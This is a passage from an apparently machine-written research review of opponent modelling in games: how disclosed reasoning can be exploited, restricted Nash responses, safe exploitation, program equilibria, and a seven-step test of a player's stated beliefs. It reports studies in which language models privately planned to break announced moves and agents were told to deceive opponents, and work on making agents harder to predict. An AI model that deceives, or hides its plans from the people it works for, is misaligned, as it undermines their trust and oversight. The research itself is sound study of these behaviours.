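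Negotiation provides contrary evidence. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale as buyer and seller, including the price, delivery time and warranty. The researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term. They gave a ranked list of the other side's preferences to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each of these four conditions.

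The models interpreted the lists correctly and referred to them early in their reasoning. But when only the seller had the buyer's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had any information. The seller often used this information to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return. When the researchers required each side to write down, before every offer, what it would give up and what it would seek in exchange, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

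This is good evidence that a reader doesn't automatically benefit from private information. It is weaker evidence about competitive games, because a buyer and seller can both gain from a good agreement, and the models may have been trying to reach one. The readers also had to do more reasoning to use what they learned. A seller who knows that a buyer cares about the price still has to work out how much to ask for and which other terms to demand in exchange for a discount, whereas in hide-and-seek, knowing what the opponent expects points almost directly to the best action. An explanation is therefore probably most dangerous when the opponent needs little further reasoning to act on it.

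In older experiments, opponents could see inside the network they were playing against. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained programs to beat fixed networks at a football video game. Some programs saw only the game. Others also saw the network's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, or its activations, or all of these. Every type with inside information did better than the programs without it. Those that saw the activations did best, and matched the final results of the game-only programs with a tenth of the training.

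This experiment probably overstates what an opponent could gain from a written explanation, because the programs received exact, up-to-date information at every step and trained against an opponent that never changed. Casper and colleagues saw this kind of access mainly as an advantage for developers, who can use it to find weaknesses sooner than outsiders would, but disclosing an explanation gives the opponent some of that advantage.

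Explanations that people can read have also helped attackers. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes studies in which attackers used explanations of a trained system to find the moments or features that mattered most to its decisions, and so attacked it more effectively. At least some of these attackers interfered with what the system observed instead of playing against it, so the results apply only partly to games.

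Disclosure is fullest in open-source games, where both players submit programs and each program can read the other's code before it acts. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. This shows that language models can use a disclosed strategy without a person explaining what to look for. But both sides disclose in these games, so neither has the one-sided advantage of a hider who reads the seeker's notes.

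### Teaching the player a false habit

An opponent can also exploit an opponent model without reading it, by controlling the evidence that goes into it. Suppose a seeker tosses a coin for the first 20 rounds of a 50-round match, then picks whichever action the hider has chosen more often. The hider picks 1 in 14 of the first 20 rounds, which doesn't lower its average score because the seeker is choosing at random. The seeker then picks 1 every time, the hider switches to 0, and the hider wins up to 30 points in the remaining rounds.

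If the habit were real, the seeker would expect to win 12 points in those rounds. If the habit has a probability *d* of being a trick, the seeker's expected total is 12(1 − *d*) − 30*d*, which is positive only when *d* is below 0.29. This is the same limit as before, so a seeker deciding whether to exploit a habit should count the risk of deception along with the risk of disclosure.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, call this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem, which Sandholm had raised in 2007. They also explain why a player can't make exploitation safe by risking only what it has already won. Suppose a player has won $50 over 50 rounds of a game with a value of zero, and spends the next 50 rounds trying to exploit the opponent with a strategy that can lose at most $1 a round on average. The opponent may have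 been playing an equilibrium strategy all along, and the $50 may have been luck. In that case the player never had an advantage, and departing from equilibrium can give it a negative expected payoff over the whole match.

In hide-and-seek too, chance can look like a habit. A hider who decides by tossing a coin will choose one of the two options at least 14 times in 20 rounds about 12% of the time. A seeker who acts on this apparent habit loses nothing on average while the hider keeps tossing the coin, but the seeker becomes predictable.

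Ganzfried and Sandholm conclude that a player can't depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still be guaranteed the value of the game. Their own poker program accepts some risk of earning less than that value. It starts as if it had already seen the opponent play some hands with an equilibrium strategy, then adds the real observations. If a seeker in hide-and-seek started with 20 imaginary rounds split evenly between 0 and 1, and then saw the hider pick 1 in 14 of 20 real rounds, it would estimate the hider's chance of picking 1 as 24 / 40, or 60%, instead of 70%. The hider would therefore need more rounds to teach the seeker a false habit. But the seeker would still pick 1 every time, because its estimate is above 50%.

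In limit Texas hold'em, their program won more than a near-equilibrium strategy did against several opponents, including entrants from recent computer poker competitions. The risk can therefore be worth taking against opponents who aren't setting a trap. Later work has found ways to control that risk. *Safe Equilibrium* notes that in repeated two-player zero-sum games, a player can keep its guarantee by adjusting how much it risks as the match goes on. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) measures a strategy's possible losses without relying on the opponent model.

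Disclosure makes this kind of deception easier. A hider who can't see the seeker's reasoning has to guess whether the seeker has fallen for the false habit. If the seeker writes "the hider favours 1, so I will pick 1 from now on", the hider knows when to switch. If the seeker later writes that the hider seems to have changed, the hider knows when to stop.

### What an opponent could learn anyway

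An opponent can learn about a player's plan from the player's actions, even without an explanation. A seeker who chooses by coin toss has only a 1-in-32 chance of picking 1 five times in a row, so a hider who sees this happen has reason to suspect a fixed plan. An explanation hurts the player only to the extent that it reveals more than the actions already do. It reveals the most when the plan is new or changes often, or when it depends on cards that the opponent may never see.

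*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) considers an AI agent that negotiates a health insurance premium for a user with a private budget of $3,000. The other side may be able to infer the budget from the agent's offers, even if the agent never mentions it. Adding carefully chosen randomness to the offers made these inferences 43–50% less accurate in 3,000 simulated negotiations, and 90.4% of the negotiations still succeeded. The simulations followed the paper's own model of bargaining, so the method may work less well against real negotiators.

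In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) call interpretability "a double-edged sword" in adversarial settings, because whatever helps people understand a system can also help an opponent predict it. They study agents that are harder to predict from their behaviour but still perform their tasks well.

### When the explanation is wrong

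One reply to the whole argument is that an inaccurate explanation may reveal little. Sobotka and colleagues found that language models often describe their opponents inaccurately, and the models may not act on what they state. An opponent who trusts such a statement could be misled.

How much this protects a player depends on what the explanation gets wrong. Suppose the seeker's pick matches its stated plan in a fraction *f* of rounds. A hider who always picks the opposite of the plan earns an average of 2*f* − 1 a round. The hider earns 1 if the pick always matches the plan, 0.5 if it matches three quarters of the time, and nothing if it matches half the time.

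When *f* is below one half, a hider who trusts the plan loses. But a hider who compares the seeker's stated plans with its picks over enough rounds may notice that the seeker usually does the opposite, and can then exploit that pattern. The explanation reveals nothing about the seeker's next pick only if *f* is one half, and then it doesn't help a researcher predict that pick either.

An explanation can help the opponent even when it describes the opponent wrongly, if the player acts on that mistake. Suppose the hider favours 0, but the seeker believes it favours 1 and picks 1 every time. The seeker's explanation is wrong about the hider but still accurately describes what the seeker plans to do. A hider who reads it learns the seeker's next move and which false belief to maintain.

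## The case that a player can be open without being exploited

A seeker who tosses a coin in every round can safely tell the hider so. The seeker's average payoff is 0 whatever the hider does, so the hider gains nothing from knowing. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, players in every two-player zero-sum game have a strategy they can safely reveal in the same way. This equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against every opponent strategy, including the one an opponent would choose after reading it.

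The player must still hide the result of each random draw. Knowing that the seeker tosses a coin doesn't help the hider, but a hider who sees how the coin landed before picking wins every round. The player must also hide private information such as its cards. In the three-card game from *GENSTRAT*, a player can safely announce how often it bluffs in equilibrium, because an opponent with the queen still does equally well by calling or folding. But if the player announces that it holds the jack, the opponent will call every bluff. A language model that reasons in writing about a hand usually mentions both its cards and its chosen action, so publishing its reasoning is much riskier than publishing its strategy.

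The coin-tossing seeker has no opponent model and doesn't need one. In games with several equilibrium strategies, an opponent model can safely help a player choose the one that wins most against a particular opponent. Any other change it makes to play moves the player away from equilibrium, and only that departure needs to be kept secret. A player that stays very close to equilibrium therefore has little to lose by being open. *GENSTRAT* estimates that a best response would gain little against some language models, which suggests that they already play this way, at least in small games.

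### Limiting the departure

A player can also depart from equilibrium by a limited amount. Suppose the seeker picks 1 with probability 0.6 against the hider who picks 1 with probability 0.7. The seeker earns 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 a round on average, and if the hider finds out and always picks 0, the seeker loses 0.2 a round on average. A seeker who always picks 1 earns 0.4 a round on average but risks losing 1 a round if the hider finds out.

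*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) expresses this kind of limit as a floor on the player's worst-case payoff. The player starts from a strategy whose worst-case payoff it knows, and considers only strategies whose worst case is at most a fixed amount lower. If the seeker starts from the coin toss and accepts a worst case of −0.2, it can pick 1 with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. A seeker who believes that the hider favours 1 would choose 0.6. If that belief is wrong, or the hider learns the strategy, the seeker loses no more than 0.2 a round on average.

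### Restricted Nash response

In poker, the player has thousands of decisions to adjust, and it isn't obvious which departures are worth the risk. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed the restricted Nash response to find the ones that are:

1. Write the opponent model as a complete strategy.
2. Set up a modified game in which the opponent must follow that strategy with probability *p* in each hand and can otherwise play as it likes. The player can't tell which kind of hand it is in.
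3. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game and use the player's half of it.

Setting *p* = 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and setting *p* = 1 gives a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that for any *p* above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the modelled opponent. The player can therefore raise or lower *p* until the exploitability is acceptable.

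In hide-and-seek, the method switches abruptly between having the seeker toss a coin and having it pick 1 every time. If *p* = 0.6, the hider could lower its overall frequency of 1 to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 by always picking 0 when free. It can therefore also reach 0.5, which cancels the habit, so the seeker tosses a coin. If *p* = 0.8, the lowest the hider can reach is 0.56, so the seeker always picks 1. The switch comes at *p* = 0.71, which corresponds to the break-even risk of 0.29 because 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

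Poker allows a more gradual trade-off. Johanson and colleagues found that the player could greatly reduce its exploitability while giving up only a small part of its winnings against the modelled opponent. They built opponent models of seven programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em, typically from 5 million observed hands each, and computed both an approximate best response and a restricted response to each model. They chose *p* so that the restricted responses had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A player who always folds loses 750.)

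The table shows winnings in the same unit for four of the seven models. A60 and A80 are very weak programs, while PsOpti4 and S1399 play close to equilibrium. The averages cover the seven programs and CFR5, a near-equilibrium program.

| Modelled program | Best response against it | Restricted response against it | CFR5 against it | Best response, average against all eight | Restricted response, average against all eight |
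|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |

The best responses won the most from the programs they targeted but lost on average across the whole field. The restricted responses kept between a quarter and nearly all of those winnings and won on average.

Playing CFR5 against everyone would have averaged 56, though, which is better than two of the four restricted responses in the table. The response to A60 beat CFR5's average only because of its score against A60. Against the other seven programs, it averaged about 7, compared with about 51 for CFR5. A limited departure caps the damage from a wrong opponent model but doesn't remove it.

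Johanson and colleagues also tested a program that switched between four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. It won more than CFR5 did against two competition programs that they had not used to build the responses. A version that switched between four best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can still earn less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that in some games a player can exploit an opponent without this risk. In 2011, Ganzfried and Sandholm had thought that any player who departed from equilibrium to exploit an opponent had to accept it.

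Their method relies on "gifts", which are opponent strategies that do worse than the value of the game against one of the player's equilibrium strategies. When an opponent plays one, the player is ahead on average without taking any risk, and it can safely risk that amount later.

One version of the method keeps a running budget *k*, which starts at 0. In each round, the player chooses the strategy that earns most against its opponent model, among those with an exploitability of at most *k*. It then updates the budget:

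*k*<sub>new</sub> = *k* + *u* − *v*

Here *v* is the value of the game, and *u* is the average payoff of the player's strategy against the action the opponent took. Because *u* is an average over the player's own random draws, a lucky draw doesn't increase the budget. This avoids the error of the player in the earlier example who won $50 by chance and treated it as money to risk.

The budget can't fall below 0, because the chosen strategy never risks more than *k*. The final budget equals the total of *u* − *v* over all rounds, so the player's expected total is at least the value of the game times the number of rounds. This holds even against an opponent who knows the player's strategy in every round, as long as the draws stay hidden.

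In hide-and-seek, the budget stays at 0. A seeker who tosses a coin averages 0 against either pick, so no hider strategy is a gift. The seeker therefore can't exploit even a hider who always picks 1 without risking a loss.

Suppose we add a third option for the hider, standing in the open, which gives the seeker 1 point whatever it picks. The value of the game is still 0, because a sensible hider never uses this option. If the hider uses it once, the seeker's budget rises to 1. The seeker could then pick 1 with probability 0.6 for at least five rounds, risking 0.2 in each, and still be sure of averaging at least 0 over the match. Against the 0.7 hider, the seeker would gain an average of 0.4 extra points in total from those five rounds.

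Poker opponents can make many mistakes that benefit the player, called gifts, but these can be hard to count. An opponent who folds doesn't show its card, and whether the fold was a mistake can depend on that card.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested several safe methods in Kuhn poker, the three-card game that Hoehn used. The more aggressive methods clearly won more than a player that chose only among equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents that adapted during the match, all the safe methods did better than an unrestricted best response.

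These guarantees set a minimum for the player's average payoff but don't protect any winnings above it. If the seeker publishes its opponent model, the hider can drop its habit, and the seeker then loses its extra 0.4 points. An open player can therefore still secure the value of the game, but it usually can't keep exploiting an opponent who pays attention.

### Announcing a move first

When the players' interests are not completely opposed, a player can gain by revealing its plan. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) uses the payoffs below, with the first driver's payoff listed first.

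| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| First driver goes straight | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

If neither driver knows what the other will do, one equilibrium is for each to swerve with probability 0.75, and each earns 22.5 on average. But if the first driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the second gets 0 by swerving and −30 by going straight. The second driver therefore swerves, and the first gets 40. Game theorists call this kind of binding choice a commitment.

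Here, seeing the opponent's plan hurts the player who sees it. The second driver would have been better off unable to see the steering wheel fly out, because the first driver would then have had less reason to throw it. Throwing the wheel is also dangerous, because if both drivers do it at the same moment, each gets −30.

A commitment can also help both players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the first player can either take 1 point or take nothing and give the second player 10. A self-interested first player takes the 1 point, and the second player gets nothing. If the second player can bind itself to give back 5 of the 10 points, the first player gives it the 10 and each ends up with 5.

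Neither effect exists in a two-player zero-sum game, where a player that commits to an equilibrium strategy gets the value of the game and no other commitment can guarantee more.

### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to cooperate unconditionally doesn't help, because the other player still earns more by defecting. With Hutter's payoffs, each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the other gets 0. A player needs a conditional commitment, such as "I cooperate if you do".

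Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how two players can make conditional commitments by submitting programs that read each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest such program, CliqueBot, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets a payoff of 30. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 10. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is called a program equilibrium.

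CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") instead searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since a valid proof can't be wrong, no program can trick DupocBot into cooperating and then defect.

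Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot find the proofs they need and cooperate, if they can search for long enough proofs. This isn't obvious, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other that depends on a proof about itself. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight different programs would play against each other. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, each player used DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appeared in all of these equilibria.

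Partial openness can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also gave each program a partial signal about which program it faced, and measured how much of the uncertainty the signal removed. In one test, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that it faced a program it would cooperate with. Every equilibrium ended in mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, but full cooperation became possible at 48%. When the programs had to be certain before cooperating, cooperation required full transparency.

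Hutter asked whether players could learn to cooperate in this way without anyone designing the programs. Two learning agents repeatedly played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and adjusted their strategies after each game. Each agent could predict how the other would respond to it and act on that prediction. It had to ignore the prediction at least 0.1% of the time, which kept the two agents from predicting each other's predictions forever.

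In Hutter's experiments, agents that adjusted their strategies only to score more against the current opponent learned to defect every time, although each could see the other's full strategy. When Hutter started them close to a cooperative strategy, cooperation lasted a few hundred adjustments and then declined. Agents that also considered how their own changes would affect the opponent's next adjustment did far better. After 1,000 adjustments, they averaged about 29 of the 30 points possible from mutual cooperation.

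The same agents had more trouble in the game of chicken. Sometimes one of them learned to go straight nearly every time and forced the other to swerve. With some settings, both went straight and crashed. Transparency let them influence each other, but each scored highest in a different outcome.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

Programs such as DupocBot work only if a reader of the other side's strategy can tell what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this ability in December 2025. Language models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models were less accurate on strategies that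 used random choices.

In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. After each stage, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own, and the programs could read each other's code while they ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

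The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage and much less afterwards, but the agents kept reacting to each other. From the second stage on, only 9.9% of new programs showed no connection to the opponent's previous one. The researchers also simulated a population in which more successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the honest and the deceptive type could persist. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

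Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. In each round, one player receives an endowment, reads the other's strategy, and either shares the endowment equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided which choice the endowed player's strategy implied. Glass ran all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each against itself.

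Sharing only with players who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored lowest, at 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, repeated the judgements and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings, respectively.

The rules favoured cooperation. Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before, so receiving one share made up for giving about five. The result also depends on which nine strategies took part. But written strategies seem to work better than the programs in earlier contests. Glass recounts that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored the opponent's code and played at random, because attempts to analyse it had failed badly.

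These results are compatible with *GENSTRAT*'s finding that models won more when they could read their opponent's program, because *GENSTRAT* used zero-sum games and programs that couldn't react to being read. In the cooperative games, a strategy can reward a player who reads it for behaving well.

### Large games and extra players

One objection is that a player can announce an equilibrium strategy only if it has one. Even two-player limit hold'em, the game Johanson and colleagues studied, has about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states. They used a simplified version with about 6 billion states that treats similar hands as the same, and they note that a strategy may be more exploitable in the full game. Researchers have since come very close to solving limit hold'em, but no-limit hold'em is much larger. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note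 that strong programs for it still rely on simplified versions.

An approximate equilibrium strategy still gives some protection. If its exploitability is 0.01 a hand, an opponent who reads it can gain at most that much. In a large game, though, the player may not know how exploitable its strategy is. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the player more exploitable than before.

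An equilibrium strategy usually requires random choices, which the language models in *GENSTRAT* rarely made. A model that says it will choose by coin toss but always picks 1 will lose to a hider who watches its picks. Giving the model a random number generator whose output the opponent can't see would fix this.

With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy may not protect the player using it. Suppose three players each pick 0 or 1, and a player whose pick differs from both of the others gives each of them 1 point. If everyone tosses a coin, each averages 0 and nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of the players secretly toss a single coin and both follow it, the third differs from them half the time and loses 2 points each time, an average loss of 1 point a round. This happens whether or not the others have read the third player's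 strategy.

Ganzfried (2016) argues in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that there is no compelling theoretical reason to play an equilibrium strategy outside two-player zero-sum games. A player can still limit its losses in these other games. Damer and Gini developed a method related to the restricted Nash response for two-player games that aren't zero-sum. It accounts for how confident the player is in its prediction, how much it is willing to lose, and how a best-responding opponent would react to the player's strategy.

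### Announcements that nobody can check

The coin-tossing seeker doesn't need the hider to believe its announcement, because a hider who doubts it can't do any better. But the driver in chicken needs to be believed, because if the second driver thinks the steering wheel is a spare, it may go straight, and both crash.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this point. If a player can always switch to a different action without changing the information the other program receives, its action must be a best response to the other player's action. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes in which neither randomises between programs are those of the original game, where players can't read each other's programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

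It is often easy for a language model to abandon a plan it has announced. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games in which they planned privately, announced an action and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. Some models also treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted for all ten rounds.

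Unenforced announcements can still be useful when the players want to coordinate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four small open models in four repeated games. When the models could exchange one sentence before playing, they changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time, down from 63.8%. Steadier play isn't necessarily more profitable, and in hide-and-seek it would be a weakness.

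*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a pair of models that could not communicate. One defected in round 6 to test the other, and by round 20 both had settled into defection, which lasted until the game ended in round 30. Models allowed to announce their next move could recover from such a breakdown, because the partner did not have to infer their intentions from past actions.

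Enforcement matters more when players are tempted to break their word. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four games in which each player gains by not cooperating while the others do. Without a way to commit, the models captured 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They captured 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator that had published in advance what it would do in every case, and 80% when they could make binding contracts for payments between players.

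The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves, so they could use enforceable promises without a person designing them. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, gained much less than average from both mediators and contracts.

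## How to inspect and test a game player's view of its opponent

A system's view of its opponent can be wrong, differ from what the system states, or have no effect on its choice of action. Most experiments look for only one or two of these faults. A researcher can look for all three with one procedure, and hide-and-seek is a convenient game for it.

### A test in seven steps

1. Program the opponents, so that the true probability of every pick is on record. Include one that tosses a fair coin. A system that reports a habit in that opponent is inventing it.
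2. Ask for a forecast before each action, as a probability. To measure the forecast without influencing play, put the question to a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.
3. Score the forecasts against simple baselines, such as always answering 50%, expecting the opponent to repeat its last pick, or using its frequencies so far.
4. If the network's activations are available, train a probe to predict the same probability. For a fair comparison, use the probe's training games to fit a simple correction to the system's verbal answers too, which Sobotka and colleagues did not do.
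5. Replace the stated belief with the true one, then with one from a different match. Use rounds in which the two beliefs call for different actions. If the action doesn't change, the system isn't acting on the statement.
6. Compute the regret of each action from the opponent's true probabilities.
7. Assign matches at random to three arms: no statement, a private statement, and a statement that the opponent can read. In the disclosed arm, use opponents that can change strategy, and show some of them a statement from another match. This separates the effect of the content from the effect of having something extra to read.

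A further arm, in which the player receives the opponent's true strategy, shows how much the player could have gained. In *RevengeBench* (2026), for example, an AI agent writes a program to beat an opponent and revises it over several rounds. The agent has either no information about the opponent, a reconstruction of the opponent's code based on its behaviour, or the actual code. Suppose the agent earns 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 points a round in these three conditions. The reconstruction then provides two thirds of the possible gain, (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.4 − 0.1). If even the actual code doesn't help, the problem is in how the agent uses an opponent model, and a better reconstruction won't solve it.

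These comparisons need many rounds. Each round of hide-and-seek scores 1 or −1, so a researcher needs about 1,570 rounds in each arm, or 31 matches of 50 rounds, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points a round. This assumes that rounds are independent, and the number is usually higher when players adapt to each other.

### Payoff, forecast error and regret

Suppose the hider picks 1 with probability 0.7. One seeker forecasts 0.9, and another always forecasts 0.5. Both forecasts are off by 0.2, so their squared error is the same, 0.04. But a seeker acting on the forecast of 0.9 would pick 1, the best action, while a seeker acting on the forecast of 0.5 would have no reason to prefer either pick.

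The table adds some other forecasts, for a seeker that best-responds to each one and tosses a coin if the forecast is 0.5. Log loss, another common measure of forecast error, penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

| Forecast | Squared error | Average log loss | Seeker's pick | Average payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
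| 0.51 | 0.036 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.69 | Coin toss | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.044 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

A prediction of 0.9 has a worse log loss than one of 0.5, although only 0.9 leads to the best action. Predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 are almost equally accurate but lead to opposite choices.

Low regret doesn't show that the player has a good opponent model, either. A seeker that habitually picks 1 has no regret against this hider, but it has a regret of 0.8 against a hider who picks 1 only 30% of the time. Testing the seeker against several opponents or asking it for forecasts exposes the habit.

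Payoff also depends on luck. A seeker who always makes the best pick fails to finish ahead of the 0.7 hider in 15% of ten-round matches, and a seeker who picks by coin toss wins at least seven rounds in 17% of them. Regret removes this luck because it uses the hider's probabilities instead of its actual picks. But regret as computed here covers only the current round. If a seeker exploits a habit so openly that the hider drops it, each of the seeker's picks may still have been the best one at the time, and only the total payoff shows the loss. A researcher therefore needs to report all three measures separately.

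With human opponents, the true probability is usually unknown, so the researcher has to score forecasts against actual picks. Against the 0.7 hider, scoring this way adds 0.21 to the average squared error of every forecast, so the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 both score 0.25 and a perfect forecast scores 0.21. The ranking of the forecasts stays the same on average, but it takes more rounds to establish.

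### Judging the opponent model apart from the player

In research on poker, Borghetti (2008) developed weighted prediction divergence, described in *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments*. It measures how well an opponent model predicts, regardless of the results of the program that uses it. The measure revealed ways to improve an opponent model that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It can also show that an opponent isn't playing an equilibrium strategy and may therefore be exploitable.

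Borghetti also calculated how much a perfect opponent model could be worth in a given game. The method gives one player an "oracle" that reveals the opponent's cards, strategy or next action, and then works out the value of the changed game. In hide-and-seek, an oracle that reveals the hider's next pick is worth 1 point a round, but one that reveals the hider's strategy is worth nothing if the hider picks by tossing a coin. These limits depend only on the game, so a researcher can find out whether a better opponent model could improve play before building one.

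Another approach is to have the model watch a game instead of playing it. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) showed a language model the moves two players made over several rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The model had to identify each player's strategy from a list of 19 and explain its reasoning. The list includes always playing rock, random play with various biases, and reactive rules such as copying the last move. Wang and Liu object to win rate as a test of understanding because it combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in one number. Because an observer makes no moves, it can't win by luck or change the evidence it is given.

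Wang and Liu turn the observer's answer into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and compare these with the true probabilities. They measure the difference using log loss (which they call cross-entropy), squared error (the Brier score), and the error in expected payoff. These measures can disagree. Suppose every round is a draw, but the observer predicts a win, a draw and a loss with probability one third each. The true and predicted expected payoffs are both 0, so the payoff error is 0, but the Brier score is (1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67, which is a large error.

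They also average the three measures into one score, called the Union Loss, which has some of the same problems as win rate. The average assumes that the Brier score runs from 0 to 1, but with three outcomes the Brier score can reach 2, so it can count for more than intended. Log loss is rescaled across all the pairs of strategies in the test, so adding a pair can change the scores of the others.

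An observer can also forecast results accurately without identifying the strategies. If one player picks at random with equal probabilities, wins, draws and losses are equally likely whatever the other does. Wang and Liu therefore also record how often the observer names the right strategies. Testing whether it would use that knowledge as a player requires the belief replacement in step 5.

### Reading reasons at scale

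In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected 31,949 moves from seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a short written reason. The players were language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and programs with known strategies. Two other language models, versions of Gemini and Claude, then read a random tenth of the reasons and labelled each one by whether it modelled the opponent.

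Gemini answered yes for 73.0% of the reasons and Claude for 85.5%. They agreed on 86.6%, but two coders with these rates would agree on 66.3% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(0.866 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.60.

This is only moderate agreement. The same figures imply that in about 97% of the disagreements, Claude counted a reason that Gemini did not. Careless mistakes would have produced disagreements in both directions, so the gap almost certainly comes from Gemini's stricter definition, which required an explicit hypothesis about the opponent. A researcher could avoid this by using separate codes for reacting to a past move, predicting the next one and naming a strategy.

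None of these codes shows whether the reason is true. In one match, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that an opponent who had cooperated six times in a row was either always cooperating or copying Gemini's last move. The opponent was actually playing win-stay, lose-shift. All three strategies keep cooperating with a partner who cooperates, so Gemini couldn't have used that record to distinguish them. A fair scoring method would penalise Gemini for leaving out a strategy that fit the evidence, but not for failing to pick the right one.

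Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasons a model gives drive its moves, and some of their best evidence comes from mistakes. In a tournament where every round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini almost always defected. In a rare exception, it miscalculated the expected length of a match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated to build a long relationship. The move fits the wrong calculation better than the real situation, as we would expect if the calculation influenced it. But this is a single case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might produce a calculation that justifies cooperating.

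They also found that OpenAI's models retaliated after 76.2% of defections when their reasons modelled the opponent, and never when they didn't, but only about 23 reasons didn't. The coding may also have created part of the link between modelling and retaliation, because it is hard to explain retaliation without mentioning what the opponent did. Editing the reason and checking whether the move changes would be a stronger test.

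### Networks that produce no language

A chess network doesn't output reasons, so a researcher has to work with its inputs, activations and moves. Some of these networks take skill ratings as inputs. Maia-2, for example, uses the ratings of both players to predict the move a human would make. It is itself an opponent model, since a program could use it to predict a human opponent's replies.

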